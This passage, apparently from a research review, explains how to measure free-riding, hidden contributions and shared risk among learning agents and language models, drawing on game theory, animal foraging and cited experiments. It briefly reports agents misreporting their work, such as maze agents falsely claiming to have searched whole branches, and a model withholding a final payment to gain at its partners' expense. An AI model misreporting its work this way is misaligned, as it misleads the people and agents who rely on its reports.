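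Training on a team reward increased the amount of reviewing, which suggests that reviews help but doesn't prove it. On two of three coding benchmarks, a team of copies scored lower than one copy working alone. Measuring what the reviewers add would require running the same teams with reviewing disabled.

The first test of a supposed specialist is to disable the service it seems to provide. Suppose two agents water a crop and earn 12 each, while a third carries seeds and never waters. The experimenter reruns the environment with the third agent unable to carry seeds but still able to do everything else, including harvest. If the other two now earn 7 each, its seeds had added 10 to their combined reward. If they still earn 12 each, they did not need its seeds. Removing the agent would give a less clear answer, because the others would lose its seeds but also gain the plants it used to harvest.

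Even if the seed carrier provides a real service, the two agents that water may be worse off than they would be if all three shared every job. One can test this by training a group that shares the work. If sharing gives each agent 10, the two that water gain from the division of labour, even if the seed carrier earns 20. If sharing gives each agent 15, the two that water are doing worse than they would without specialization, and part of the seed carrier's extra income comes from their loss.

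In this comparison, a group that shares the jobs may do badly simply because it has not learned to coordinate. In the river-cleaning game, for example, a team with one shared policy gathered almost no apples. It is therefore best to give the generalists the same training time and separate networks, and to use the best result from several runs.

### When counting goes wrong

#### Work that is invisible or only apparent

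Some contributions, such as restraint in harvesting, leave no action to count. Detecting restraint requires comparing an agent's harvest with what it could have taken. The experimenter can also see some work that the other agents cannot. In the berry game, an agent's body takes on the colour it last planted, so its neighbours can see that colour but not when or how much it planted.

The opposite mistake is to count activity that contributes nothing. In the swarms with individual rewards, 26% of messages in the second half of training only asked for another agent's number, compared with 3% under the team reward. An agent can also seem to take part in a discussion by going along with the group without doing its own reasoning, which adds a vote but no evidence. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) calls this behavior "cognitive loafing".

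Some apparent contributions even do harm. In the maze task, agents told one another that they had finished searching a branch, but some had seen half of it or less. In those cases, the exit was in that branch 13% of the time. Swarms in which an agent read a false report about the exit's branch succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other swarms.

Offers of help are weak evidence too. The share of *Avalon-M1* teams in which a specialist planned or offered to help a colleague rose from 10% to nearly 60% during training. But the same model came to contribute less in a public goods game without punishment. At the midpoint of training, it contributed an average of 81% of what it had, and by the end it contributed about half.

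#### Work that pays off later

Upkeep often brings benefits long after the work is done. On the farm described earlier, agents weed in summer and spread seeds in winter, so a count taken only in summer would miss the sowing. In the berry game, if no one recolours it again, a plant recoloured at step 500 can help for the remaining 7,500 steps of the episode, while one recoloured at step 7,900 can help for only 100. A simple tally gives both the same credit. An agent may also make a lasting contribution and then look idle for the rest of the episode, so the count has to cover whole episodes.

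#### Work that seems unnecessary

Testing one agent at a time can miss joint contributions, just as it can miss joint harm. Suppose fire can reach a stand of trees by only one route, and two agents each keep a gap open along it. If the test closes one gap at a time, each will seem worthless, because the other still stops the fire.

The spare gap also insures against the other being overgrown. If each gap independently has a 20% chance of being overgrown when a fire arrives, one gap stops 80% of fires and two stop 96%, so the second stops 16 more fires in every 100. Averaging over the order in which the agents add their gaps credits each agent with stopping 48 fires in every 100.

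*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) describes a more extreme case. In its game, each language-model agent can either answer its own question for a reward or give up reward to uncover a hazard in another agent's case and post a warning. Malenfant separately measures how often agents uncover hazards, pass on the warning and act on it, and whether the team succeeds.

After an automatic method rewrote the instructions for one model, Muse Spark 1.1, its team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which its agents paid to check for hazards fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The model had learned that the option that looked best was always the unsafe one. The agents no longer needed the checks, so none of them were free-riding on the others. But when Malenfant removed this pattern from the game, success fell to 12.5%, and when the option that looked worst became the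 unsafe one, it fell to zero.

How often an agent contributes may also depend on the payoffs. In another experiment, Malenfant varied how much of the team's success went to the agent that had to give up some of its reward to check. GPT-5.6 Sol never checked when its share was slightly less than what it gave up, and always checked when its share was slightly more. Claude Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where checking lowered its own reward. If both had been tested only with a generous share, they would have looked equally willing to contribute.

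## Checking who bears the risk

An agent may do its share of the upkeep and leave its neighbours unharmed in most episodes, but still get its high reward from a gamble whose losses would fall on them. The last check is therefore whether the agent takes a real risk and bears the losses itself.

### Three measures of risk

Suppose a forager that stays near home earns 10 in every episode. A forager that roams earns 40, but in a fraction p of episodes a fire catches it and it loses 100, which leaves it at −60. Roaming then earns 40 − 100p on average, which is more than staying earns as long as p is below 30%.

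The standard deviation measures how widely an agent's rewards spread around their average. This is the same variation that was counted as variance within agents in the earlier split. For roaming, the standard deviation is 100√(p(1 − p)). The probability of loss is the share of episodes in which the agent ends below some baseline. The 10 from staying home is often a better baseline than zero, because that is what the agent gave up by roaming.

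Neither measure shows how bad the bad episodes are. For that, one can average the rewards in the worst cases, a measure known as conditional value at risk. Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, define it for a reward X as

CVaR = E[−X | −X ≥ v]

where E is the average and v is the loss that marks off the worst share of episodes, such as the worst quarter. The minus signs turn rewards into losses. The table leaves them out, so a lower number is worse.

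| Strategy | Average | Standard deviation | Chance of a loss | Average in the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying | 10 | 0 | 0% | 10 |
| Roaming, fire in 20% of episodes | 20 | 40 | 20% | −40 |
| Roaming, fire in 35% of episodes | 5 | 48 | 35% | −60 |
| Staying, with a windfall of 100 in 20% of episodes | 30 | 40 | 0% | 10 |

The forager with the windfalls has the same standard deviation as the roamer at 20%, but it never does worse than an ordinary stayer. So a wide spread alone doesn't show that an agent accepts losses.

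A clean record is weak evidence of safety when losses are rare. If a fire reduced an agent's reward by 4,000 but struck in only 1% of episodes, roaming would earn nothing on average, yet 37% of roamers would get through 100 episodes without a loss (0.99¹⁰⁰). After n episodes without a loss, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of a loss per episode is below about 3/n. Measuring exposure is quicker than waiting for losses. In the simulated forest, each step on a tree carries a known chance of fire, so counting those steps gives an agent's expected number of burns.

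### Lucky users of a bad strategy

Suppose 15 of 30 foragers roam and 15 stay, and the chance of fire is 35%. In a typical episode, about ten roamers earn 40 each, the stayers earn 10 each, and the other five roamers end at −60. Anyone who studied the top earners to find out what works would learn to roam, although roaming earns 5 on average and staying earns 10.

Adding up more episodes corrects this slowly. If fires strike the roamers independently, the chance that at least one of the 15 has a higher total than every stayer is 99% after ten episodes and still 86% after 100. It falls below 1% only after about 1,000 episodes. Remeasuring the high earners in fresh episodes works sooner, because the lucky roamers will then average about 5, like the rest.

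The problem gets worse as the number of competitors grows. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March, in which each firm draws its performance from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. When there are very many firms, the top performer is likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean.

The effect is already large with 30 competitors. Suppose steady agents' scores have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while risky agents' scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10. A risky agent beats a steady one only 31% of the time. But with 15 of each, the expected top score is about 22 for the risky agents and about 13.5 for the steady ones.

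Early luck can also build on itself, as when a hit song gets more airplay because it is a hit. Liu and Tsay describe an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American singles charts from 1980 to 2008. Acts that had reached the top 20 saw their next single peak at only 40 to 45 on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects. This is a reason to look at the agents just below the top, who are the stayers in the foraging example.

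With enough training, a learner that bears its own losses should stop roaming at 35%, because staying earns more. If many agents keep roaming at such odds, either they have not finished learning or someone else is bearing part of the loss.

### Private and shared losses

Now suppose the fire instead destroys food worth 100, and all 30 foragers share the loss equally, at 3.33 each. If one roamer brings a 20% chance of fire, the group loses an average of 20 per episode, and the roamer's share of that is only 0.67.

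| Chance of fire | Who pays | Roamer's average | Average cost to the other 29 | Group's gain over staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | the roamer | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 20% | all 30 | 39.33 | 19.33 | 10 |
| 35% | the roamer | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 35% | all 30 | 38.83 | 33.83 | −5 |

Sharing the loss doesn't change what the group gains or loses, but it removes the agent's reason to avoid the risk. Even if a fire were certain, the roamer would keep 40 − 3.33 = 36.67, more than the 10 it could earn at home. Learners trained on their own reward would therefore all roam at any level of risk. At a 35% risk of fire, each would average 5 instead of the 10 they could all earn by staying home.

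Risk-taking of this kind harms others, as free-riding does. The roamer keeps the whole benefit but bears only a thirtieth of the loss. This harm is harder to notice than idleness because it occurs only in the 20% of episodes that go badly.

Sharing losses isn't always exploitation. If all 30 foragers roam, each with a 20% chance of fire, and share every loss, each still averages a reward of 20, but the standard deviation falls from 40 to about 7, provided the fires are independent. This is insurance, and it is fair because they all take similar risks and cover one another. It becomes unfair when one agent roams and 29 stay home, and it no longer reduces the variation in reward when a single fire causes all the losses at once.

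#### Why the agent's own rewards can mislead

When the loss is shared, the roamer earns either 40 or 36.67, and each stayer earns either 10 or 6.67. Their rewards have the same standard deviation, about 1.3. By that measure, the roamer seems to take no more risk than anyone else, although it creates all the risk. The spread of an agent's own rewards measures the risk it bears, which can differ from the risk it causes.

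Extending the replacement test to the worst cases shows what losses the roamer causes. When a typical agent takes the roamer's place, the stayers' average rises by only 0.67, but their average in the worst fifth of episodes rises by 3.33. The roamer's share of the risk is its own loss divided by the total loss in those episodes. This share is 100% if the roamer alone bears the loss and 3.3% if all 30 agents split it equally.

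A fire in the simulated forest causes both private and shared losses. Only an agent standing in a burning cell is penalized, but every agent that fed nearby loses the trees. A roamer that leaves a gap overgrown can therefore be taking both a private and a shared risk.

### The collective-risk dilemma

Researchers study shared losses with a game called the collective-risk dilemma. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment, in which people played in groups of six and each player started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had not contributed, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, a simulated catastrophe wiped out everyone's savings with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%.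 Most groups missed the target, and only about half reached it even when the probability was 90%.

Suppose five players each contribute 20, an equal share of the target, and the sixth contributes nothing, so the fund stops at 100. The sixth player is gambling that no catastrophe will follow, and is also risking the 20 that each of the others has left.

| Chance of catastrophe | Each player's payoff if the sixth contributes | Sixth player's average if it withholds | Average of each other player |
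|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 30% | 20 | 28 | 14 |

At 90%, the gamble is bad for everyone, including the player that takes it. At 30%, the sixth player gains 8 by withholding and the other five lose 30 between them. (Those five have also misjudged the odds. Below 50%, the group does best if nobody contributes, which at 30% would give each player 28.)

The sixth player does take a risk, since it could lose 40 and each of the others could lose only 20. The standard deviation of its payoff is twice theirs, so a test based only on varying rewards and real losses would classify it only as a risk-taker. But it is also a free-rider, and the others' remaining 100 is at stake along with its own 40.

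In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) also prove that within one group, whoever contributes less has the higher expected payoff, whether or not the group reaches the target, unless a catastrophe is certain. All the players depend on the same fund and the same draw, so their payoffs differ only by what they held back.

#### When some agents have less to lose

In the original game, a catastrophe is equally likely to ruin each player. Merhej, Melo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity*, gave agents different chances of being hit. They simulated 200 simple reinforcement learners that played in random groups of six. Each agent could contribute a tenth of its wealth or nothing. If fewer than three of the six contributed, each agent faced its own chance of losing 70% of its remaining wealth.

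The average risk was fixed at 50%, with half of the agents above it and half below it by the same amount. Groups reached the target less often as the difference between the halves grew. The agents at low risk cut their contributions by more than the agents at high risk raised theirs. The success rate fell most steeply when the low-risk half faced no risk and the other half faced certain loss.

The effect also depended on the average risk. Setting agents' risks 10 percentage points above or below the average had little or no effect on success when the average was 30% or more, but reduced success when it was 10%. The payoffs may explain this. Merhej and colleagues measure a payoff by the change in the logarithm of an agent's wealth, so a contribution lowers it by 0.105 and a disaster by 1.204. Only agents whose risk is above 0.105/1.204, or about 9%, are better off when everyone contributes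 than when nobody does. When the average was 10%, the low-risk agents faced no risk, so they had nothing to gain from reaching the target.

An agent that faces no risk and doesn't contribute is not a risk-taker, because the loss falls entirely on others. But Merhej and colleagues point out that an agent that underestimates its risk can behave the same way. That agent will suffer losses itself when the disaster comes. Since the two agents' contributions look the same, you need a record of the losses to tell them apart.

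#### Contributions that barely follow the odds

"Accepting" a risk suggests the agent would behave differently if the odds changed. Huynh and colleagues tested this by having five language models play the original game against copies of themselves, at eleven levels of risk from 0% to 100%. Four of the models contributed about 20 units each at every level above zero. Human groups, by comparison, reached the target in half their games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

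Extreme caution could explain steady contributions when there is some risk, but it can't explain why four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. The researchers then reworded the game in neutral terms and told the models that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution out of 40.

| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
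|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When the goal was stated, most models stopped contributing to protection they didn't need, but only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk. Ignorance of the odds does not fully explain why the others didn't. When the researchers asked separately which strategy would earn more, Claude Haiku and Gemini mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but they still contributed the same amount at every level.

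Qwen usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Its five scripted partners always paid their share, so the fund ended at 118, one payment short of the target. If the chance of catastrophe is then 90%, Qwen can expect to keep 2.2 units and each partner 2. If Qwen had paid once more, all six would have kept 20. By withholding the last 2 units, Qwen became the highest earner by an expected 0.2 units but reduced each partner's expected earnings by 18.

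In games between copies of Qwen, the model skipped the last payment as often when the group needed it as when it didn't, so it seems to have been following the number of the round rather than taking a deliberate gamble. For this reason, it is useful to change the odds and see whether an agent's behaviour changes, as well as measuring its losses. If the behaviour stays the same, the agent may still be exposed to risk, but there is little reason to call it bold.

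Huynh and colleagues calculated which models would spread if players tended to imitate those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, Qwen did best. At 90% risk, groups formed through this imitation reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, Gemini, which almost always paid exactly its share, did best at moderate and high risk.

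### When playing safe harms the others

Cooperating can be the risky choice. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if enough of them take part, while each can catch a hare alone. *Avalon-M1* used a three-round version with eight copies of its model. The hunt succeeded only if at least six agents chose the stag, while choosing a hare guaranteed 4 points.

As the model's training on collective rewards went on, the share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%, and the number of successful rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47 out of three. The share of agents whose reasoning mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to between 96% and 100%, while explicitly self-interested language did not increase. The agents' stated reasons fit the incentives, although written reasoning doesn't always show what drives a choice.

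Caution of this kind feeds on itself. If each of the other seven agents chooses the stag independently with a probability of 56%, at least five of them will do so only 34% of the time. An agent that notices this has a good reason to switch to the hare, which makes the stag riskier still for those that remain. (The groups actually succeeded in about half of the rounds, twice as often as independent choices would predict, so agents in the same group tended to choose alike.)

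An agent that switches to the hare makes its own reward steadier and everyone else's less certain. If the hunt fails, that agent also earns more than those that kept hunting the stag. The variance of an agent's reward therefore doesn't prove whether it is behaving well or causing harm.

### Does caution reduce free-riding?

Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues (2026) prove in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* that caution about a partner's behaviour reduces free-riding. Ganguly and colleagues (2026) argue that caution about rewards makes cooperation harder to sustain. These conclusions seem opposed mostly because the two groups study different games and define success differently.

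#### Where contributing is the safe choice

Qu and colleagues consider agents that share a reward but pay privately for their own effort. A cautious agent evaluates a strategy x by its expected reward U against a worsened version of its partner's behaviour:

min over p of [U(x, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, y)]

Here y is the partner's actual strategy, p is the worsened one, and KL measures how much the two differ. τ sets how cautious the agent is. A small τ heavily penalises any departure from the partner's actual strategy, so the agent is nearly risk-neutral. A large τ makes the agent prepare for a much less helpful partner.

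The researchers measure free-riding by the difference δ between the amounts that effort subtracts from two players' rewards. They prove that in symmetric two-player games with a finite number of actions, no equilibrium has more free-riding than δ when τ is greater than C/δ², where C depends on the game. Halving the largest possible difference therefore takes up to four times as much caution.

In the main example, both agents get 1 if at least one of them contributes, and contributing reduces the contributor's reward by 0.4. A contributor therefore always gets 0.6, while a free-rider gets 1 if its partner contributes and 0 if it doesn't. If the partner contributes 95% of the time, a risk-neutral agent values free-riding at 0.95 and chooses it. With τ at 5, the formula lowers that value to 0.58, slightly less than 0.6, so the agent does better by contributing.

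Caution can also raise effort when every contribution helps a little. In another example, two robots push an object towards a target 1 unit away, and each is penalised for its own effort. Risk-neutral robots push with an average force of 1/3 each, although both would be better off at 0.4. With moderate caution (τ = 1, when the parameter for random variation is also 1), they average exactly 0.4. With more caution, they push too hard and their payoffs fall.

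The experiments support this. In a simple cooking game, agents shared a reward of 10 for putting an onion in a pot, but each agent lost 0.2 each time it moved. In all 30 training runs with standard independent learners, one agent learned to move and the other learned to avoid moving. With enough caution added to the same learning method, both agents worked and the team earned more. In a game of tag, cautious agents did slightly worse with their training partner but better with unfamiliar partners.

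#### Where cooperating is the gamble

Ganguly and colleagues study a stag hunt for two. The table compares its payoffs with those in the example where one contributor is enough.

| Game | Action | Payoff if the partner cooperates | Payoff if the partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contributor is enough | contribute | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One contributor is enough | free-ride | 1 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | hunt the stag | 5 | −5 |
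| Stag hunt | hunt a hare | 2 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, the hare is the safe choice. A risk-neutral agent hunts the stag if its partner does so at least 70% of the time, because 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5 = 2. Ganguly and colleagues model caution by subtracting β times the standard deviation from an action's average payoff. This lowers the value of the stag and leaves the hare unchanged. With β at 0.2, the partner has to be about 78% reliable. (The formula in their proposition gives 71%, because it contains an extra division by 10, the gap between the two stag payoffs.)

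Their experiments provide less support than the proposition does. In the theory, a positive β means risk-averse. But in the main experiment, they call β = 1 risk-seeking, and agents with that setting keep hunting the stag. In an appendix, they call β = 1 risk-averse, and cooperation there drops to about half when the partner is very erratic. As a remedy, they propose leaving the rewards alone and having agents learn more slowly from stag hunts while the partner is unpredictable.

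#### Both results can hold

The two papers' results differ because of the games they study, not because of how they measure caution. Applied to the stag hunt, the formula from Qu and colleagues also steers the agent away from the stag. If the partner hunts the stag 80% of the time, the stag is worth 3 to a risk-neutral agent but only 0.9 to an agent with τ at 0.2, while the hare is worth 2 to both. A cautious agent picks the action whose payoff depends less on its partner, which is contributing when one contributor is enough and defecting when the task needs both.

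The theorem also covers the stag hunt, whose payoffs can be written as a shared reward of 12 if both players hunt the stag and 2 otherwise, minus a private cost of 7 for each player who hunts the stag. The theorem limits only the difference between the two players' efforts, and two hare hunters make the same effort. Caution can therefore eliminate free-riding by making both agents contribute or by making neither contribute. If neither contributes, the free-rider problem of too little contribution remains, and each player gets 2 instead of the 5 they would get by hunting the stag together.

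Predicting how caution will affect a group therefore requires knowing what happens to an agent that contributes alone. In the forest, an agent that keeps its own gap open stands on ground that cannot burn, whatever its neighbours do. More cautious learners would probably clear more gaps near home and roam less. A firebreak that works only if ten agents each clear their section would be closer to the stag hunt, and caution might well make it fail.

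### Risk-takers can change roles

An experiment with people suggests that whether risk-takers are more likely to free-ride depends on the group. In *How do we decide when (not) to free-ride?*, Kim, Toyokawa and Kameda (2019) studied teams in a foraging task where each additional cooperator added less to the team's output than the one before.

With such diminishing returns, a forager often does better by doing the opposite of what others do. Suppose the wood is worth 6 to each member of the team if one forager works, 9 if two do and 10 if three do, and working reduces a forager's own reward by 2. The first worker gains 4 by working and the second gains 1, but a third would lose 1. A selfish forager therefore works if fewer than two others do, and otherwise free-rides.

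Cooperators and defectors emerged within each team over time. The researchers then put the most cooperative members together in new groups, and did the same with the least cooperative. Some of the most cooperative people became the least cooperative in their new group, and vice versa. People with a greater tolerance for risk switched more readily between contributing and free-riding, which is different from being more likely to free-ride.

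The same regrouping would be a useful test for learning agents. One could put copies of the high earners from several trained groups into one forest and ordinary agents into another, then continue training both groups. If some of the high earners stop roaming and start clearing gaps, they roamed earlier because their neighbours were already doing that work. If they all keep roaming while the gaps fill in, they depended on upkeep that they have not learned to do themselves.

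## When the others free-ride on the risk-taker

An agent that tries something new bears the losses when it fails, but others that see the result can copy a success and avoid repeating a mistake. If the explorer can't hide what it finds, exploring is a public good, and the cautious agents that don't explore are the free-riders.

### Why each agent waits for another to explore

Economists call this problem strategic experimentation. Several players repeatedly choose between a safe option with a known payoff and a risky one that may be better or worse, and everyone sees all the results.

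Suppose five foragers each earn 10 per episode near home. A distant valley has room for all of them and gives each one 16 per episode if it is rich or 3 if it is poor. They think it has a 30% chance of being rich, and one visit will show whether it is. The first visitor can expect 0.3 × 16 + 0.7 × 3 = 6.9, which is 3.1 less than it would earn at home. Afterwards, every forager can move to the valley if it is rich, for an extra 6 per episode, and stay home if it is poor. The knowledge is therefore worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 per remaining episode to each of them.

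If only one episode remains after the visit, a visitor would lose 3.1 to gain knowledge worth 1.8 to itself, so nobody goes, even though the knowledge would be worth 9 to all five foragers combined. If three episodes remain, the knowledge is worth 5.4 to each forager, so one living alone would go and gain 2.3 overall. In a group, each forager has a reason to wait, because it gains the full 5.4 if another goes.

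In seven cases out of ten, the first visitor earns 3 in that episode while the others earn 10. So an agent that explores for the group may be its lowest earner, and anyone who examines only the high earners will miss it.

### A published example with five players

In most real problems, a single trial gives only a hint. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2021) analyse such a case in *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*. A "bandit", named after the slot machine, is a choice between options with unknown payoffs. The safe option pays 1 per unit of time. The risky one pays 1.6 on average if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad, but its payments are too irregular for any single one to prove which it is. All the players see every payment, so they share a belief p, the probability that the risky option is good.

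Trying the risky option costs a player

c(p) = 1 − (0.3 + 1.3p)

in expected payoff, which is 0.18 when p is 0.4. If the information from the trial is worth b to each player, a self-interested player tries the option only if b exceeds c. For a group of five, the trial is worthwhile if 5b exceeds c, so at p = 0.4 the information has to be worth only 0.036 to each.

| Who decides | Experimentation stops when p falls to |
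|---|---|
| Five players acting for the group | 0.27 |
| One player alone | 0.45 |
| Five players in the symmetric equilibrium of the standard game | 0.40 |

The five self-interested players keep experimenting a little longer than one player would alone, because good news may encourage the others to experiment too. But below 0.53 they already spend only part of their time on the risky option. At 0.54 the risky option gives the same average reward as the safe one, so the players spend all their time experimenting only when they give up almost no expected reward by doing so.

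(The published thresholds of 0.27 and 0.45 fit a good option that pays 1.5. With the stated 1.6, the paper's formula gives 0.23 and 0.41, so the five would give up at almost the same belief as a lone player.)

### How a group can overcome the waiting

In the standard game, a player's choice depends only on the current belief, so nobody can respond to a player that shirked earlier. Hörner and colleagues prove that free-riding can disappear once players can respond. Everyone experiments until the belief reaches the group's threshold, and if one player stops early, the others stop too.

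The threat works because a player left to experiment alone would stop anyway when the belief is between 0.27 and 0.45. A player that shirks would end all experimentation, so it has to compare what it gives up by running its own trial with the value of everyone's trials, just as the group would.

This requires players to see one another's choices and results, and to be able to revise their own choices often. Good news also must not make them so optimistic that they would ignore the threat. If part of the payoff is informative and fluctuates continuously, players' beliefs move in small steps and free-riding can disappear completely.

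If news arrives only as sudden successes, the result depends on how much one success reveals. In a second example, a success at the group's threshold would raise the belief from 0.27 to 0.65. Even a lone player would then continue, so the threat is weaker. In the best equilibrium, the group stops at a belief of about 0.40, compared with 0.45 in the standard game. If a single success proves that the option is good, the threat does not work, and the group stops where a lone player would.

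People may not behave this way even when they could. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Hoelzemann and Klein (2020) in which the players took turns experimenting instead. Independent learners may find the threat even harder to use, because an agent whose policy responds only to what it currently sees can't punish earlier shirking.

Agents that control their own information can also choose whether to share it. Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour (2026), in *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents*, point out two poor equilibria. In one, nobody shares anything. In the other, one agent explores and broadcasts its results while the rest free-ride. The explorer has no reason to stop, since it would explore just as much if it were alone.

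One remedy is to share results only with agents that explore. A common plan assigns each agent an option to try. Each agent then shows the others which option it tried, and only those that followed the plan receive the results. Agents must show their choices before they see the results, because otherwise an agent could exploit a known option, collect everyone else's discoveries and then leave. If agents can verify one another's actions and rewards, no agent can gain by being the only one to depart from this arrangement.

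Without such a rule, an agent can gain a lot by watching others. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) measures an agent's regret, the total reward it loses by not choosing the best option from the start. A free-rider that watches a competent explorer can keep its regret below a fixed limit no matter how long the game lasts, while the explorer's regret usually keeps growing.

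#### What language models do when they can watch

Experiments with language models suggest that whether a group benefits from seeing each other's choices depends on the game. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of a small model play six games for 20 rounds each, and varied how many other agents' past choices each could see. In a bandit game, where agents could learn from each other's trials, seeing more tended to raise the group's total reward. In a public goods game, the group did best when agents saw no one else's individual choices, because seeing them spread free-riding.

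But seeing a good option can end the search for a better one. Agents in *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) settled on good options that their peers were using and stopped trying the rest. This free-riding can't be the whole problem, however. When the researchers forced agents to explore independently, those using one of the models tried 1.27 more options on average, but agents that could learn from others still did not reliably beat agents working alone.

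### Producers and scroungers

In the bandit games, the explorer earns no more than those that watch it, and often less. An explorer usually earns more than its free-riders only if it keeps some advantage, such as the first share of what it finds. Biologists describe this situation with the producer-scrounger game, in which producers search for food and scroungers join producers that have found some.

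Suppose ten foragers feed on patches of 20 fruits. Each round, one producer finds a patch, and every producer is equally likely to be the finder. The finder eats 4 fruits before the scroungers arrive, then shares the other 16 equally with them. With n producers there are 10 − n scroungers, so each share is 16/(11 − n). A scrounger gets a share every round, while a producer gets a share plus the first 4 fruits, but only in one round out of n on average.

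| Producers | Average of each producer | Average of each scrounger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 2.89 | 1.78 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 3.2 |

If x is the size of a share, the two tactics yield the same reward when (4 + x)/n = x. Since x = 16/(11 − n), this means 4 = (n − 1) × 16/(11 − n), which gives n = 3. Each agent then gets 2, and none gains by switching, since a producer that began to scrounge would get 1.78 and a scrounger that began to search would get 1.57. The equilibrium is therefore three producers and seven scroungers.

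For any group, Dubois and Richard‐Dionne (2020), in *Consequences of multiple simultaneous opportunities to exploit others’ efforts on free riding*, give the equilibrium share of producers as

a/F + 1/G

where a is what the finder eats first, F is the size of the patch and G is the number of foragers. Here it is 4/20 + 1/10 = 30%. If the finder had no head start, only one forager would search. With a head start of 10 fruits, six would, and with 18, all ten. Dubois and Richard‐Dionne also show that scrounging declines when several patches turn up at once, because the scroungers have to spread out among them.

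#### When the lone producer is rich

In the first row of the table, nine foragers live on what one producer finds. The producer earns three and a half times as much as each of them, so someone who saw only the rewards might suspect it of exploiting the group. This arrangement isn't stable, because a second forager could raise its reward from 1.6 to 2.89 by searching.

Bad luck alone can keep the others from searching. In *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, Ilan, Katsnelson and colleagues (2013) let house sparrows search in sand of two colours. In one colour, a tenth of the wells held about 80 seeds each and the rest were empty, an average of 8 per well. In the other, every well held one seed. Only some birds came to prefer the risky colour, while others learned to prefer the certain seed. The researchers attribute the difference to luck in the birds' own searches.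 A bird that tries ten risky wells has a 35% chance of finding nothing. The cautious sparrows still got some of the rich finds by joining birds that took the risk.

In *Stable producer–scrounger dynamics in wild birds*, Aplin and Morand-Ferron (2017) studied five wild populations and found that individuals specialized as producers or scroungers and kept to their roles over three years. Birds that arrived late or learned the feeding task slowly were more likely to scrounge.

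#### Why scrounging can be the safer choice

In the example with three producers, everyone averages 2 fruits per round, but a producer gets 6 in one round out of three and nothing in the other two, a standard deviation of about 2.8. A scrounger gets 2 every round, so its standard deviation is zero. The producers are the risk-takers, and the scroungers get a steady supply of fruit from the producers' irregular finds.

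According to *Risky decisions* (Wu and Giraldeau, 2005), models that include chance generally assume that producing is the riskier tactic. Consistent with this, Koops and Giraldeau (1996) found in *Producer–scrounger foraging games in starlings* that more scrounging went with less variation in food intake.

Copying where others feed can have a similar effect. *Reproductive skew affects social information use* (Smolla, Rosher and colleagues, 2019) simulated some foragers that sampled patches at random and others that copied foragers already feeding. When patches differed greatly in quality, the copiers' harvests varied less than the random samplers'. Copiers ended up on poor patches less often, but they also had fewer very large harvests. When patches were similar in quality, harvests varied by a similar amount in both groups.

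However, scrounging isn't always safer. In *Zebra finches in poor condition produce more and consume more food*, David and Giraldeau (2012) found that producing gave the birds they studied steadier rewards and more food than scrounging did. They suggest that the safer tactic depends on group size and how clumped the food is.

### Taking risks for a shared goal

An agent may also take a risk that offers it no higher reward. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) simulated five small language models that use energy for every word they generate and regain it by answering questions correctly, with harder questions restoring more. An agent that runs out is deactivated and can return only if another donates energy to it. The researchers told the agents to maximize either their own energy or the group's total, and ran each version five times for up to 30 rounds.

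With the individual goal, no model donated in the main experiment. The three smallest models stayed active throughout, while the two larger ones used more energy and ran out in every run. With the group goal, one of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations, mostly to revive the larger ones. It ran out of energy at least once in two of the five runs, and another small model did so in one run. Hansen and colleagues conclude that these two small models seemed willing to accept a greater risk of deactivation for the group's goal.

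The small models also took more risks. In every version of the experiment, the group goal raised their share of hard questions by 4 to 18 percentage points, while the larger models attempted fewer. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt matters less under a shared goal because others may make up for the loss.

But the sacrifice probably didn't help the group. Each small model gained more energy from its work than it spent under the individual goal, but none of the five agents did under the group goal. The five agents' combined active rounds rose only from about 109 to 112 on average, while the number of questions they attempted fell from about 107 to 95. The donors kept reviving agents that used energy faster than they earned it. These differences are uncertain because each version had only five runs, but they show why an agent's willingness to take risks for others is not enough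 to establish that it contributed.

### What removing the explorer can reveal

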